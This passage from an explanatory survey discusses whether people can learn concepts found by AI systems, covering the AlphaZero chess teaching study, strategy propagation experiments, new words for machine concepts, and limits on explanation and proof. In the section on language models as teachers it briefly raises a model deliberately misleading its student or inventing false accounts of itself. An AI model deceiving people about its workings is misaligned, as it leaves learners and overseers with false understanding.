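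The researchers divided the puzzles at random between the first and third phases. They gave the players no verbal explanations and didn't tell them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

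All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one puzzle, the task is to choose White's ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring out pieces and control the centre. AlphaZero moves the same bishop further, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. White seems to have gained nothing, since the bishop is where the grandmaster put it and Black has had a free pawn move.

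But the pawn move has weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, White lets Black take the queen and gets a knight and a bishop in return. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points and the two smaller pieces are worth 6 together, so most players would reject the exchange. White doesn't get a quick attack for it either, and goes on developing pieces. White stands better with the black pawn on h6, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

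Another puzzle on the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king, which opens the position at a bad moment for Black. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but the plan behind it "not natural". The player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats for long-term aims, often to improve the placement of the pieces. They acknowledge that their description may miss much of it, and that it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. When they mapped how the concept relates to ones that people have already labelled, they found links to gaining space and recapturing material. If the grandmaster did learn this concept, a person can apply it to new cases even though nobody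 can yet describe it properly.

Grandmasters also already know how to provoke a weakness and how to sacrifice a queen, but they had not thought of combining the two here. Schut and colleagues conjecture that people learn to associate certain ideas with certain kinds of position, and that AlphaZero has formed different associations. For example, it puts less weight on the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If they are right, the players failed partly because they were not in the habit of looking for such moves.

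### Other explanations for the improvement

The results are harder to interpret because a grandmaster who has seen a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero might simply start looking for strange moves, without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so a reminder to do so should help them less than it would help others.

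A control group could have settled the matter by studying AlphaZero's lines from random positions and then taking the same final test, as the second student network did. The human chess study had no such group, and one would have been hard to assemble with so few world champions to recruit. The study that taught people to tell men's retinas from women's also had no control group.

The numbers are also small. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the paper reports a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12, which looks too low. Whole-number changes with eight gains, three ties and two losses imply a standard error of at least 0.3, calculated in the usual way across the 13 concepts. The improvement would still probably not be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept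 and say that firm conclusions need a larger one.

The result is evidence that people can learn some of M minus H, but even a larger study of this kind could not measure how much. The filters keep only concepts that an AI student has already learned from examples, and the method looks only for concepts that a single sparse direction can represent.

### Passing a strategy from person to person

A machine's discovery becomes part of human knowledge only if the people who learn it also pass it on. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this, with 1,155 participants and a comparison group without machines.

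The participants played a game in which they made ten moves through a network of linked points. Each link added or subtracted points from their score, from −50 to +400. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because the losing links led to a part of the network where links added 400. In a simplified version, a cautious player might gain 100 on every move and finish with 1,000 points. A player who lost 50 on each of the first two moves and then gained 400 on each of the other eight would finish with 3,100. People tend to avoid immediate losses, so Brinkmann and colleagues expected few participants to find this strategy.

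The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen of the populations contained only people. In the other 15, the first generation had five people and three machine players, and all later generations had only people. The machines had learned the game by trial and error. In the five minutes set aside for practice, they trained on 1,000 networks, while people practiced on six.

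From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. The participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, copied them, and tried the same network themselves. They then played new networks while the computer recorded their moves for the next generation. Every network was different, so memorising a route did not help.

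Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 populations that had started with machines, people in the next generation learned it. It survived to the last generation in nine of these populations and died out in the other six. The populations that had started with machines scored about 405 points more than the human-only ones in the first generation of learners, but the difference shrank to about 229 points by the last.

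Brinkmann and colleagues also asked participants to write down their strategy, and told them that nobody in the next generation would see what they wrote. In each generation after the machines, about 30 to 50% of participants mentioned accepting losses on purpose. The strategy had therefore spread through demonstrations alone, and many learners could still describe it.

### Discovery difficulty and transmission difficulty

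Brinkmann and colleagues explain their results by separating how hard a strategy is to discover from how hard it is to learn from someone who knows it. The strategy in their game was hard to discover but easy to learn from others. The same was true of the clue for sexing day-old chicks.

In a computer simulation of the experiment, the researchers found that machines made a lasting difference only if their strategy was hard for people to find themselves but not too hard to pass on. If it was too hard to pass on, it disappeared after the machines had gone. Learners also had to copy the most successful players, and the benefit vanished when they copied someone at random. People therefore need to recognise that the machine's strategy is better, which is easy in a game with scores. In the experiment, 90% of the first learners chose a machine as their teacher.

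A system can also make superhuman predictions without people learning any skill from it. Brinkmann and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its predictions have not yet given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold, so people still use it as a tool.

The experiment is better evidence than the chess study that people can learn from machines, but what they learned was less alien. The strategy was to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, which people already do when they pay for a course. Participants had the concepts they needed but failed to try the right strategy. The researchers had also designed the game so that the strategy would be hard to find but easy to teach. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often patterns inside real networks are both hard to find and easy to teach.

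### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go is the clearest case outside the laboratory. People had played it for thousands of years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so they'd had plenty of time to find good strategies themselves. Brinkmann and colleagues cite research which found that AlphaGo's innovations significantly improved human play. They also cite a study of opening moves that found subtler changes, which look less alien when compared with the game's longer history.

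A player can improve without understanding the game better. Schut and colleagues point out that chess players mostly learn from programs by asking about particular positions and moves. A Go player who does the same could memorise strong openings without knowing why they work. She would play better in the positions she had studied, but an overall measure of playing strength would not show whether she had memorised moves or learned a new concept that she could use anywhere. Kim's view that players don't know how to generalise move 37 is consistent with this.

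### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they were learning, and a concept without a name is hard to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues propose that people create new words, or neologisms, for the concepts they want to exchange with machines. Chess players already do this among themselves with terms like "fork" and "pin", which came out of shared games and long discussion. Analysis would be very long-winded without them.

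A useful word has to leave out the right amount of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and a word like "thing" conveys very little. Hewitt and colleagues see the same problem in explanations of AI systems. A complete list of a network's calculations is too detailed to help anyone, and a statement such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to show when the program will do it. People could also combine a new term with words they already have, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Giving a feature an unfamiliar name, instead of calling it something like "sentiment", also reminds researchers not to assume that it matches the human idea.

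To test this, the researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. They used preference data, which are answers labelled to show which ones better express the intended meaning. As in the later experiment that produced "lack", training changed only the new word's numbers. One word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. A third stood for what the model itself treats as a good answer, which let the researchers see what kinds of response the model favours.

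The first two words taught human concepts to a machine. Only the third went from machine to people, and the experiment with it shows a way to study a machine concept but doesn't show that people have learned one. Hewitt and colleagues accept that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. They argue that a successful new word has to name something just beyond what people already understand, so that people can learn it with help.

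Hewitt and colleagues doubt that researchers could do without new words by mapping every component of a large model. They draw a comparison with biology, where scientists have mapped all the connections in the nervous system of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, but the map has not been enough for them to understand how it works.

### Language models as teachers

AlphaZero can show its moves but cannot discuss them. A language model can hold a conversation, so it could find out what a learner doesn't understand and adapt its lessons. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose agentic interpretability, in which a model takes the initiative in a conversation, keeps track of what the person knows, and helps her understand how the model works. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as sparse autoencoders, in which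 researchers examine a model that takes no active part.

Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, and introduce a concept with an invented name, "super_chess_37". It would then create puzzles to find the gaps in her understanding, and she could ask why her own move was worse. Schut and colleagues had suggested something similar, because the grandmasters in their study could only read AlphaZero's lines and could not try alternatives against it.

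To check whether she has learned the concept, a researcher would show her new positions and ask whether the concept applies to each. The researcher could then compare her answers with the model's. If the model can't supply reliable answers, the researcher would have to measure something less direct, such as whether her chess rating goes up.

The proposal includes no experiments. One difficulty is that models often can't explain their own behaviour, so a fluent tutor might make up an explanation and leave the learner with a false account of the model. Kim and colleagues suggest that a person and a model could work out some of the answers together, with the person posing new cases and the model reporting what it would do.

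A model might also mislead its student deliberately. Kim and colleagues say that inspective methods may be better for safety-critical work, partly because researchers can miss important behaviour if they rely on conversation. They also suggest combining the two approaches. A researcher could alter a model's activations while it explains itself, and check whether the explanation fits the change.

### Explanations that models rate highly but people do not learn from

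A related experiment gives some reason for caution about models as teachers. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, use a strict test of whether a machine has taught people something. They compare two similar groups on new problems, one that studied examples alone and one that also received the machine's explanation:

Benefit = average score with explanation − average score without it

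Earlier systems had passed this test with explanations that experts adapted by hand from machine-learned rules. In one study, people learned a winning strategy for a simple game from such explanations. In another, people used them to rediscover merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. Writing these explanations takes expert effort for every new subject, so Ai and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could write them.

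They chose a strategy for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test is the one that comes closest to dividing the remaining suspects in half. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the expected information from a test, in bits, is:

Information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, and four suspects remain whatever the result. A test that separates one suspect from the other seven gives only about 0.54 bits, because it usually leaves seven.

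A learning program found the strategy from examples and expressed it as a set of logical rules. Two language models described the rules in plain English, and another model combined their descriptions into an explanation. A panel of models graded the resulting explanations higher than the ones experts had written for earlier studies. But the grades did not reliably indicate correctness, because some high-scoring explanations made the critical error of ignoring the circuit's structure. Ai and colleagues checked the top quarter themselves and chose correct ones for the lessons.

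The participants then had to choose the best first test in 15 problems. Some problems involved circuits, while others involved using the same strategy to find a blockage in a system of water pipes or a number in an ordered list. People who had read the model-written explanations did no better than people who had learned from examples alone. Short explanations by experts helped only learners who had started with higher scores.

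Ai and colleagues think the explanations were too complex for the task. Earlier work on the same question found that an explanation can even do harm if following it takes more effort than solving the problem unaided. The model judges had marked down the handwritten explanations for lacking context and depth, so they may have been rewarding the detail that hindered the learners.

The study is exploratory, and current language models are more capable than the ones it used. It also tested fixed texts, not the conversations that Kim and colleagues have in mind. A tutor that quizzed its students might detect that they were confused and give them something shorter. But Kim and colleagues also suggest using language models in place of human students while developing their methods, because tests with people are slow and expensive. If models misjudge what helps people learn, as they did here, a tutor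 developed this way could teach other models very well but still teach people poorly.

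## Arguments that some patterns must stay beyond human understanding

Teaching experiments can't show that a pattern is unlearnable, because a better lesson might still succeed. Several authors instead argue from mathematics, or from the limits of the human mind, that some machine patterns must remain beyond human understanding whatever methods people invent.

### More properties than descriptions

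Pierucci and colleagues make the most general argument. They start with all the states a network could be in, such as every activation the tomato network might hold. A property is any set of these states, even an arbitrary one. "Ripe", for example, is the set of activations that score above 2.

A description is a finite string of symbols, which may be English, mathematics or computer code. All such strings fit into one numbered list, with the shortest first. If the network has infinitely many states, the properties do not fit into any such list. A nineteenth-century proof by Georg Cantor shows why. It numbers some of the states 1, 2, 3 and so on, then builds a new property that includes state 1 exactly when description 1 does not cover it, state 2 exactly when description 2 does not cover it, and so on for ever. The new property therefore differs from every description on the list in at least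 one state.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description 1 | **in** | out | in |
| Description 2 | out | **out** | in |
| Description 3 | in | in | **in** |
| New property | out | in | out |

The new property differs from description 1 on state 1, from description 2 on state 2, and from every other description on at least one state. No description on the list matches it, so there are more properties than descriptions.

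Pierucci and colleagues concede two limits to their argument. A real network stores its numbers with finite precision, so it has a finite number of states, N, and 2^N properties, each of which a long enough list of states could describe. They also accept that most properties are arbitrary divisions of the space of activations, which the network never uses. Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained model uses any properties that people cannot interpret.

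These concessions leave very little of the argument. Pierucci and colleagues count "states in which the refusal direction exceeds threshold t" as a description, so their list includes every structure that a researcher can locate, even without knowing what it means. It also includes every property that a computer program can check, because the program is a finite string. A trained network is such a program, so any distinction it makes has a finite description, consisting of its weights and instructions for finding the right place in the calculation. No real network could therefore use a property that has no description.

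The same proof applies to the positions of an ideal pendulum, which also have more properties than there are descriptions. Yet people understand pendulums, because they can work out the other positions from one equation and a starting position.

### Locating a pattern without knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues distinguish designation (locating a structure) from semantic interpretation (saying what it means), and this distinction is more useful than their proof. Researchers can do both for the refusal direction. A machine-only concept would be a structure that they could locate precisely but not interpret. Its signs would be that it recurs across inputs, that altering it has consistent effects, and that labels for it keep failing while the structure stays stable.

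Almost any large change to a model's activations will disrupt its behaviour, so researchers would have to compare the effect of an alteration with the effects of random changes of the same size. They would also need to confirm the effect on new data, because testing many structures for many effects will turn up some coincidences.

One of the paper's hypothetical structures makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". That would be a strange thing for a model to track, but it is easy to understand. Another hypothetical structure responds to a deceptive promise in a conversation, a chord sequence that seems about to end and then doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes a program's result. A person might call all four broken expectations, but the model might be grouping them by a more exact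 property that people have no word for.

Whether labels fail depends on the labelling methods available, so a structure could show all three signs this year and get a good label the next. The signs would only identify concepts people lack now. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim more than this, and they describe partial translation and eventual understanding as aims of the research.

### How long a description has to be

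When the number of states is finite, only a limited number of functions can have short descriptions. A function with three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has eight possible combinations of inputs. It can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such functions. But there are only 31 strings of four bits or fewer, counting the empty one (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so at most 31 of the 256 functions can have a description that short, whatever code people use. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives the general rule that at most 2^(k+1) − 1 functions have a description of k bits or fewer.

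With 30 inputs, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and listing the answers takes one bit for each. By Rao's rule, fewer than one function in a million has a description at least 21 bits shorter than its list, so for nearly all of them, no description is much shorter than the list. If the list were printed as text at six bytes a word, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 62 days without a break to read it. The list for 60 inputs would take around 180 million years.

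A trained model's weights are a finite description of everything it does. Reading a trillion one-byte weights as text at the same speed would take about 1,270 years. That is far too long for a person, but the weights are tiny compared with a list of the model's answers. They contain 8 trillion bits, enough to list the answers of a function with 42 yes-or-no inputs, and a black-and-white picture of seven by seven pixels already has 49. Any network that handles real photographs or text must therefore compute a very unusual function, whose description is vastly shorter than its list of answers. Most functions are beyond human understanding, but no network could learn them either.

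A network's weights may not be the shortest description of what it computes. The tomato network's four weights and two multipliers, for example, reduce to one short rule without any loss. Mathematicians call the length of the shortest program that computes a function its Kolmogorov complexity. Rao proves that an explanation shorter than a model's Kolmogorov complexity must get some inputs wrong. This is true almost by definition, since a shorter explanation that was always right would itself be a shorter program.

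Explanations can be much shorter if they may contain errors or need to cover only some inputs. For functions whose output never changes too abruptly, Rao finds that the explanation's length grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but much more slowly as the permitted error shrinks. If the explanation were a table that divided each input into ten steps, three inputs would need 1,000 entries. Doubling the number of steps for greater accuracy would raise this to 8,000, while doubling the number of inputs would raise it to a million. Finding out which inputs can be ignored can therefore shorten an explanation a great deal.

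Rao also concludes that no system of regulation can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error at once. This conclusion depends on treating "interpretable" as "short". Ayonrinde and Jaburi also connect understanding with compression, but they point out that a zip file isn't obviously easier to understand than the document it was made from. And a long description can be easy to use if it divides into parts that make sense separately.

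Explanations must also leave out some detail. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) cites a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw a map of an empire at full size, and later generations find it useless. A complete copy of a model's weights would be just as perfect and useless as an explanation. So the omissions in a short explanation don't show that people cannot understand the model. It matters whether the missing parts affect what they want to know.

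### When a shorter description exists

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect that a trained model can be compressed. To do well on new cases, a network has to exploit regularities in its training data, and regularities make a shorter description possible. A network trained on random labels can memorise them, but it learns nothing that applies to new cases. This is a good argument that useful networks have structure, but it doesn't show that a description of that structure would be short enough for a person. A description compressed from 1,270 years of reading to 100 would still be too long for anyone to read.

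Researchers also have no general way to find out how far a given model can be compressed, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every function. A shorter description may exist even if they fail to find one.

Many interpretability researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that perform particular tasks. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) frames its study around the circuit hypothesis, the idea that networks might implement their abilities through small circuits. If they do, a person could study one ability without reading all the weights.

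*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) cites Adolfi and colleagues for the result that finding the smallest circuit is intractable, meaning that, under the usual assumptions about computation, no method can do it efficiently for every network. A network with only 100 parts has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and van Rooij reported in an earlier talk, *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), that the task stays hard even without many of the obstacles researchers usually face. They also reported that it is "inapproximable", meaning that no efficient method can guarantee an answer close to the best one.

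These worst-case results show that any efficient search would fail on some networks, but trained networks may be easier to search. Researchers find circuits with approximate methods, although *Circuit Stability* notes that the result can depend heavily on how they measure performance and where they set the threshold.

The proofs also concern the difficulty of finding a circuit, not of understanding it once it is found. In Brinkmann and colleagues' terms, this is discovery difficulty. A circuit that is very hard to find may still have a low transmission difficulty, like the best strategy in their game. Computers could do most of the searching and leave people to study the result.

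### Rules without a shortcut

A short description doesn't always let people predict what a system will do. The standard example is Rule 30, which the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram discussed in *A New Kind of Science* (2002). It starts with a row of cells, each black or white, and produces the next row as follows:

- If the cell to the left is white, a cell becomes black when it or its right-hand neighbour is black.
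- If the cell to the left is black, a cell becomes black only when it and its right-hand neighbour are both white.

In the cellular automaton Rule 30, a single black cell on a white row gives three black cells in the next row, then black, black, white, white, black. The pattern soon looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell in the millionth row is to work through the million rows, and Stephen Wolfram believes there is no real shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. This was still a conjecture for Rule 30 in 2019, when he offered a prize for settling the question.

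If a neural network is irreducible in this sense, someone could know its rules completely and still have to run it to find out what it does. In a 2024 essay on machine learning, Wolfram suggested that training may work by fitting together pieces of computation that happen to be useful, much as a builder fits irregular stones into a wall. There may then be no simple explanation of how the whole network works.

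That is a real possibility, but a system with irreducible details can still have simple summaries, such as the temperature and pressure of a gas. Wolfram also expects irreducible systems to contain "pockets" of behaviour that people can predict. So irreducibility would limit how precisely people could predict a model, but they might still be able to say what many of its parts represent.

### Minds with built-in limits

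Other arguments start from the human mind. In a 1989 paper on consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if the mind's ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. A monkey, for example, cannot form the concept of an electron. McGinn saw no reason why human minds should be free of such limits.

The philosopher Colin McGinn thought that people cannot understand whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. They can observe their experiences by looking inward, but not the brain processes behind them. If they examine a brain, they find objects in space and nothing that leads them to the idea of experience. McGinn thought neither method could give them the concept that connects experience to the brain.

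This reasoning doesn't apply easily to neural networks. McGinn's case depends on people having only two partial views of the thing they want to explain, whereas researchers can read and change every number in a network. Networks may still have properties that people cannot understand, but his argument about consciousness gives no reason to think so.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general case in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its structure limits the thoughts it can have. He argued that anything that thinks must have some structure, giving the example of bricks, which have very little structure and no beliefs. He added that it is hard to see how a mind could have structure without some such limit.

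Fodor's argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish where the limits are. It also applies to neural networks, which have structures of their own. Even if people and machines both have limits, it doesn't follow that some patterns lie within a machine's limits and permanently outside ours. The argument leaves open whether writing, diagrams and computers can extend the limits of an unaided mind.

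### Could anyone recognise an untranslatable concept?

Donald Davidson's 1974 paper "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme", the best-known reply to claims of this kind, attacks the idea that a way of thinking could be so different from ours that nothing in it would translate. Davidson argued that to recognise some activity as speech, we have to work out what the speakers believe and mean, and we can only do this by assuming that they are right about most things by our own standards. We need this broad agreement even to make sense of our disagreements with them. If we could translate none of the activity, we would have no grounds for calling it a language.

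The argument applies to machine concepts through Harding's requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. A researcher who can't say what a structure is about can't say when it is wrong, so she can't test whether it meets this requirement. The three signs that Pierucci and colleagues propose do not include misrepresentation, so a follower of Davidson could accept that a structure shows all three and still deny that it is a concept, because it might just be a mechanism with regular effects.

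Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine had raised the opposite worry, that too many translations might fit. In his example, a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears, and can't tell whether the word means the rabbit, its ears or something else. Demichelis compares this with an image classifier that learned what wolves look like from photographs that all had snow, so its "wolf" label could mean "snow". But a researcher can show the classifier snow without a wolf and a wolf without snow, or alter its activations directly. These tests remove many of the ambiguities, though not all.

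Davidson's reply works best against the claim that a model's whole way of representing the world is alien. Language models have learned from human writing, and the experiments with the Jacobian lens found many familiar concepts in them. The reply works less well against the claim that a model sharing most of our concepts also has individual concepts that humans lack. A researcher might have good evidence that a structure represents something, because the model uses it alongside concepts she recognises, and still be unable to say what it represents.

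Thomas Nagel raised a further objection in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They could follow much of what other people say, but could never understand general relativity. If one of them adopted Davidson's argument, he would wrongly conclude that he was missing nothing. Likewise, we may be unable to recognise some concepts because of our own limits, even if there is something to understand.

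### Explaining a superintelligence to a person

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that advanced AI will be too far beyond people for them to understand it fully, even with explanations. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he claims that superintelligent systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that people will be unable to fully understand some of the accurate explanations they are given.

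His example is a network that uses a hundred facts about a person to decide whether to grant a mortgage. It could report all hundred with their weights, which would be accurate but useless. Or it could report only the two most important, which would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed. But a third option is to report the two main facts and state how far the other 98 could have changed the result. This explanation would be incomplete but true, and it may be all the applicant needs.

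Yampolskiy supports the first claim by comparing explanation to compressing a file without loss. He argues that because some strings of numbers cannot be compressed, some decisions cannot have shorter explanations. This is the counting argument again, with the same weakness. A network that works on new cases has learned regularities, so its decisions are unlikely to be incompressible.

He also draws on Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true mathematical statements have no proof within a given formal system. If decisions correspond to statements and explanations to proofs, he reasons, then some decisions have no explanation. But a network reaches its decision through a finite calculation, and writing out the steps proves that the network had to give that answer. Gödel's theorem could at most affect whether anyone can prove that the decision was correct.

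Yampolskiy's strongest point is that an explanation can be too hard for its audience. Students need a certain level of ability to follow advanced courses, and adults give children simplified or false answers because the real ones would be too hard. He expects a superintelligence to have more trouble explaining some of its decisions to the cleverest human than a scientist would have teaching quantum physics to a small child. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored that high.

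The comparison shows that explanations can fail when abilities differ, but not that they must. Four grandmasters seem to have learned from AlphaZero, although it plays better than they do. Chess skill is much narrower than general intelligence, and the researchers had selected concepts that were easy to teach, but people do not always need to match a system's ability in order to learn from it. It is also unclear what an IQ of 250 would mean for a concept, because IQ tests rank people against one another and do not measure how hard ideas are.

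Yampolskiy also compares people to simple computing machines. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, but one that can add memory as needed can. He thinks superintelligent systems will have so much more memory and speed than people that they will effectively be a more powerful kind of machine. But he admits that people belong to the same class as these systems "theoretically, given infinite time".

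### In principle and in a lifetime

That admission comes close to the position of David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that can be explained. He draws on the theory of computation, in which a universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that, similarly, a mind that can create new explanations and correct its mistakes without limit can reach any idea that any other mind can. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but people can add speed and memory with tools.

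If he is right, there are no alien concepts in the strict sense that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use. They modelled their Principle of Explanatory Optimism on his view, but they do not prove it. The part of his argument about computation is well established, but nobody has precisely defined a "class" of explainers or shown that people belong to the highest one.

Running a program is also different from understanding it. John Searle made this point in 1980 with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Similarly, someone who worked through a network's calculations by hand would get the right output without knowing what any of the numbers meant. Deutsch would agree that following rules is not enough. His claim therefore depends on people's ability to create explanations, but the theory of computation guarantees only that they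 can follow the rules.

In practice, a person couldn't even follow the rules. If a model uses each of its trillion weights once to produce a token, a person doing one multiplication a second would need about 32,000 years per token. Deutsch and Yampolskiy could therefore agree about what people can do with unlimited time and still disagree about what any actual person will ever understand.

Tools reduce some of these times far more than others. A computer can do all the multiplications for a token in a fraction of a second, and it can check a proof too long for any mathematician to read. Dividing the work also helps, since 1,270 people could read all the weights in a year, but none of them would know how their share fitted with the rest. At some point, the result has to be short enough for one person to take in, or divided into parts that she can trust without checking.

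Someone who read for eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 16 billion bytes. A description of the trillion-weight model would have to be more than 60 times shorter than the weights for her to finish it, and probably far shorter for her to understand it. None of these arguments rules out such a description, but nobody has produced one for a large language model.

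## Mathematical results that can be checked but not yet understood

A computer can check a proof that no mathematician has time to read, so people can learn that a result is true without learning why. This used to be rare because the only way to check a proof was to follow its reasoning, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* points out. In 2026, AI systems began to produce proofs much faster than people could read them, and mathematicians now have results that software has verified but nobody can fully explain.

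### What a proof checker verifies

A formal proof spells out every step of an argument in a language precise enough for a computer to check. Yang-Hui He, one of the first people to work on AI in mathematics, says in his lecture on the subject, *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), that mathematicians' favorite checker is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched in 2013.

A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user might define a number as even if it equals some whole number added to itself, and then state that if a and b are even, so is a + b. In the proof, the user writes a as r + r and b as s + s, then rearranges the sum into (r + s) + (r + s). Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or theorems it has already verified, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. Users can build on Mathlib,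 a large shared library of definitions and theorems.

In Lean, a user can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof and carry on. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean proofs of ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 contained no "sorry", so no parts had been left unproved.

The proof checker Lean cannot check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that there are infinitely many numbers n for which n and n + 2 are both prime. If she types "or" instead of "and", the claim follows from Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

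Lean also confirms a proof without explaining it. The result is the same whether the proof relies on one memorable idea or works through a billion cases.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest such map. If it had a country with only three neighbours, you could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours had left free. The smallest map needing a fifth colour therefore can't contain such a country. Appel and Haken ruled out well over a thousand more complicated arrangements in a similar way, and showed that the map would have to contain at least one of them. The calculations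 took more than a thousand hours of computer time.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody had surveyed this proof, that is, looked it over from beginning to end and seen that it worked. He argued that mathematicians who accepted it were relying partly on a kind of experiment, because they had to trust that the computer had run correctly.

Georges Gonthier later wrote a version of the proof for Coq, a checker similar to Lean. This eased much of the worry about errors, since people now had to trust one small, well-tested program instead of the one Appel and Haken had written. But the proof was still too long to survey and didn't give a simple reason why four colours are enough.

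Mathematicians also accept some human proofs that no single person has checked. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its proof fills thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. But specialists understand the parts of the proof and how they fit together, so the theorem has an explanation even if no one person knows all of it.

A more extreme case involves Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed in 2016 that you can colour each whole number from 1 to 7,824 red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but you cannot do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

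There are more than 10²³⁰⁰ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so their program had to rule out many colourings at once. For example, if 5 and 12 are both red, 13 has to be blue. If 84 is also blue, 85 has to be red, because 13, 84 and 85 form another triple. When a chain like this ends in a triple of one colour, every colouring that starts with the same choices fails. The full proof takes up about 200 terabytes, which would take someone about 250,000 years to read at the speed used earlier for a model's weights.

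Each step is as easy to understand as the one about 13, but together the steps don't show what, if anything, is special about 7,825. Some facts may have no explanation much shorter than a list of cases.

### The murmurations of elliptic curves

Machines can also find mathematical patterns for people to explain. In 2017, Yang-Hui He trained a neural network on Calabi–Yau manifolds, geometric shapes that physicists use in string theory. It learned to predict certain properties of a shape with over 90% accuracy, but he got no new theorem or idea from it. "Accuracy without interpretation is an oracle, and an oracle is not mathematics," he says. In his later work on elliptic curves, however, he and his collaborators found out what made the predictions possible.

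An elliptic curve is defined by a kind of cubic equation, such as y² + y = x³ − x. This equation has infinitely many solutions in whole numbers and fractions, while y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two. A curve with finitely many such solutions has rank 0, and a curve with infinitely many has rank at least 1. He, Lee and colleagues note in *Murmurations* (2026) that nobody has a proven method for calculating the rank of every curve.

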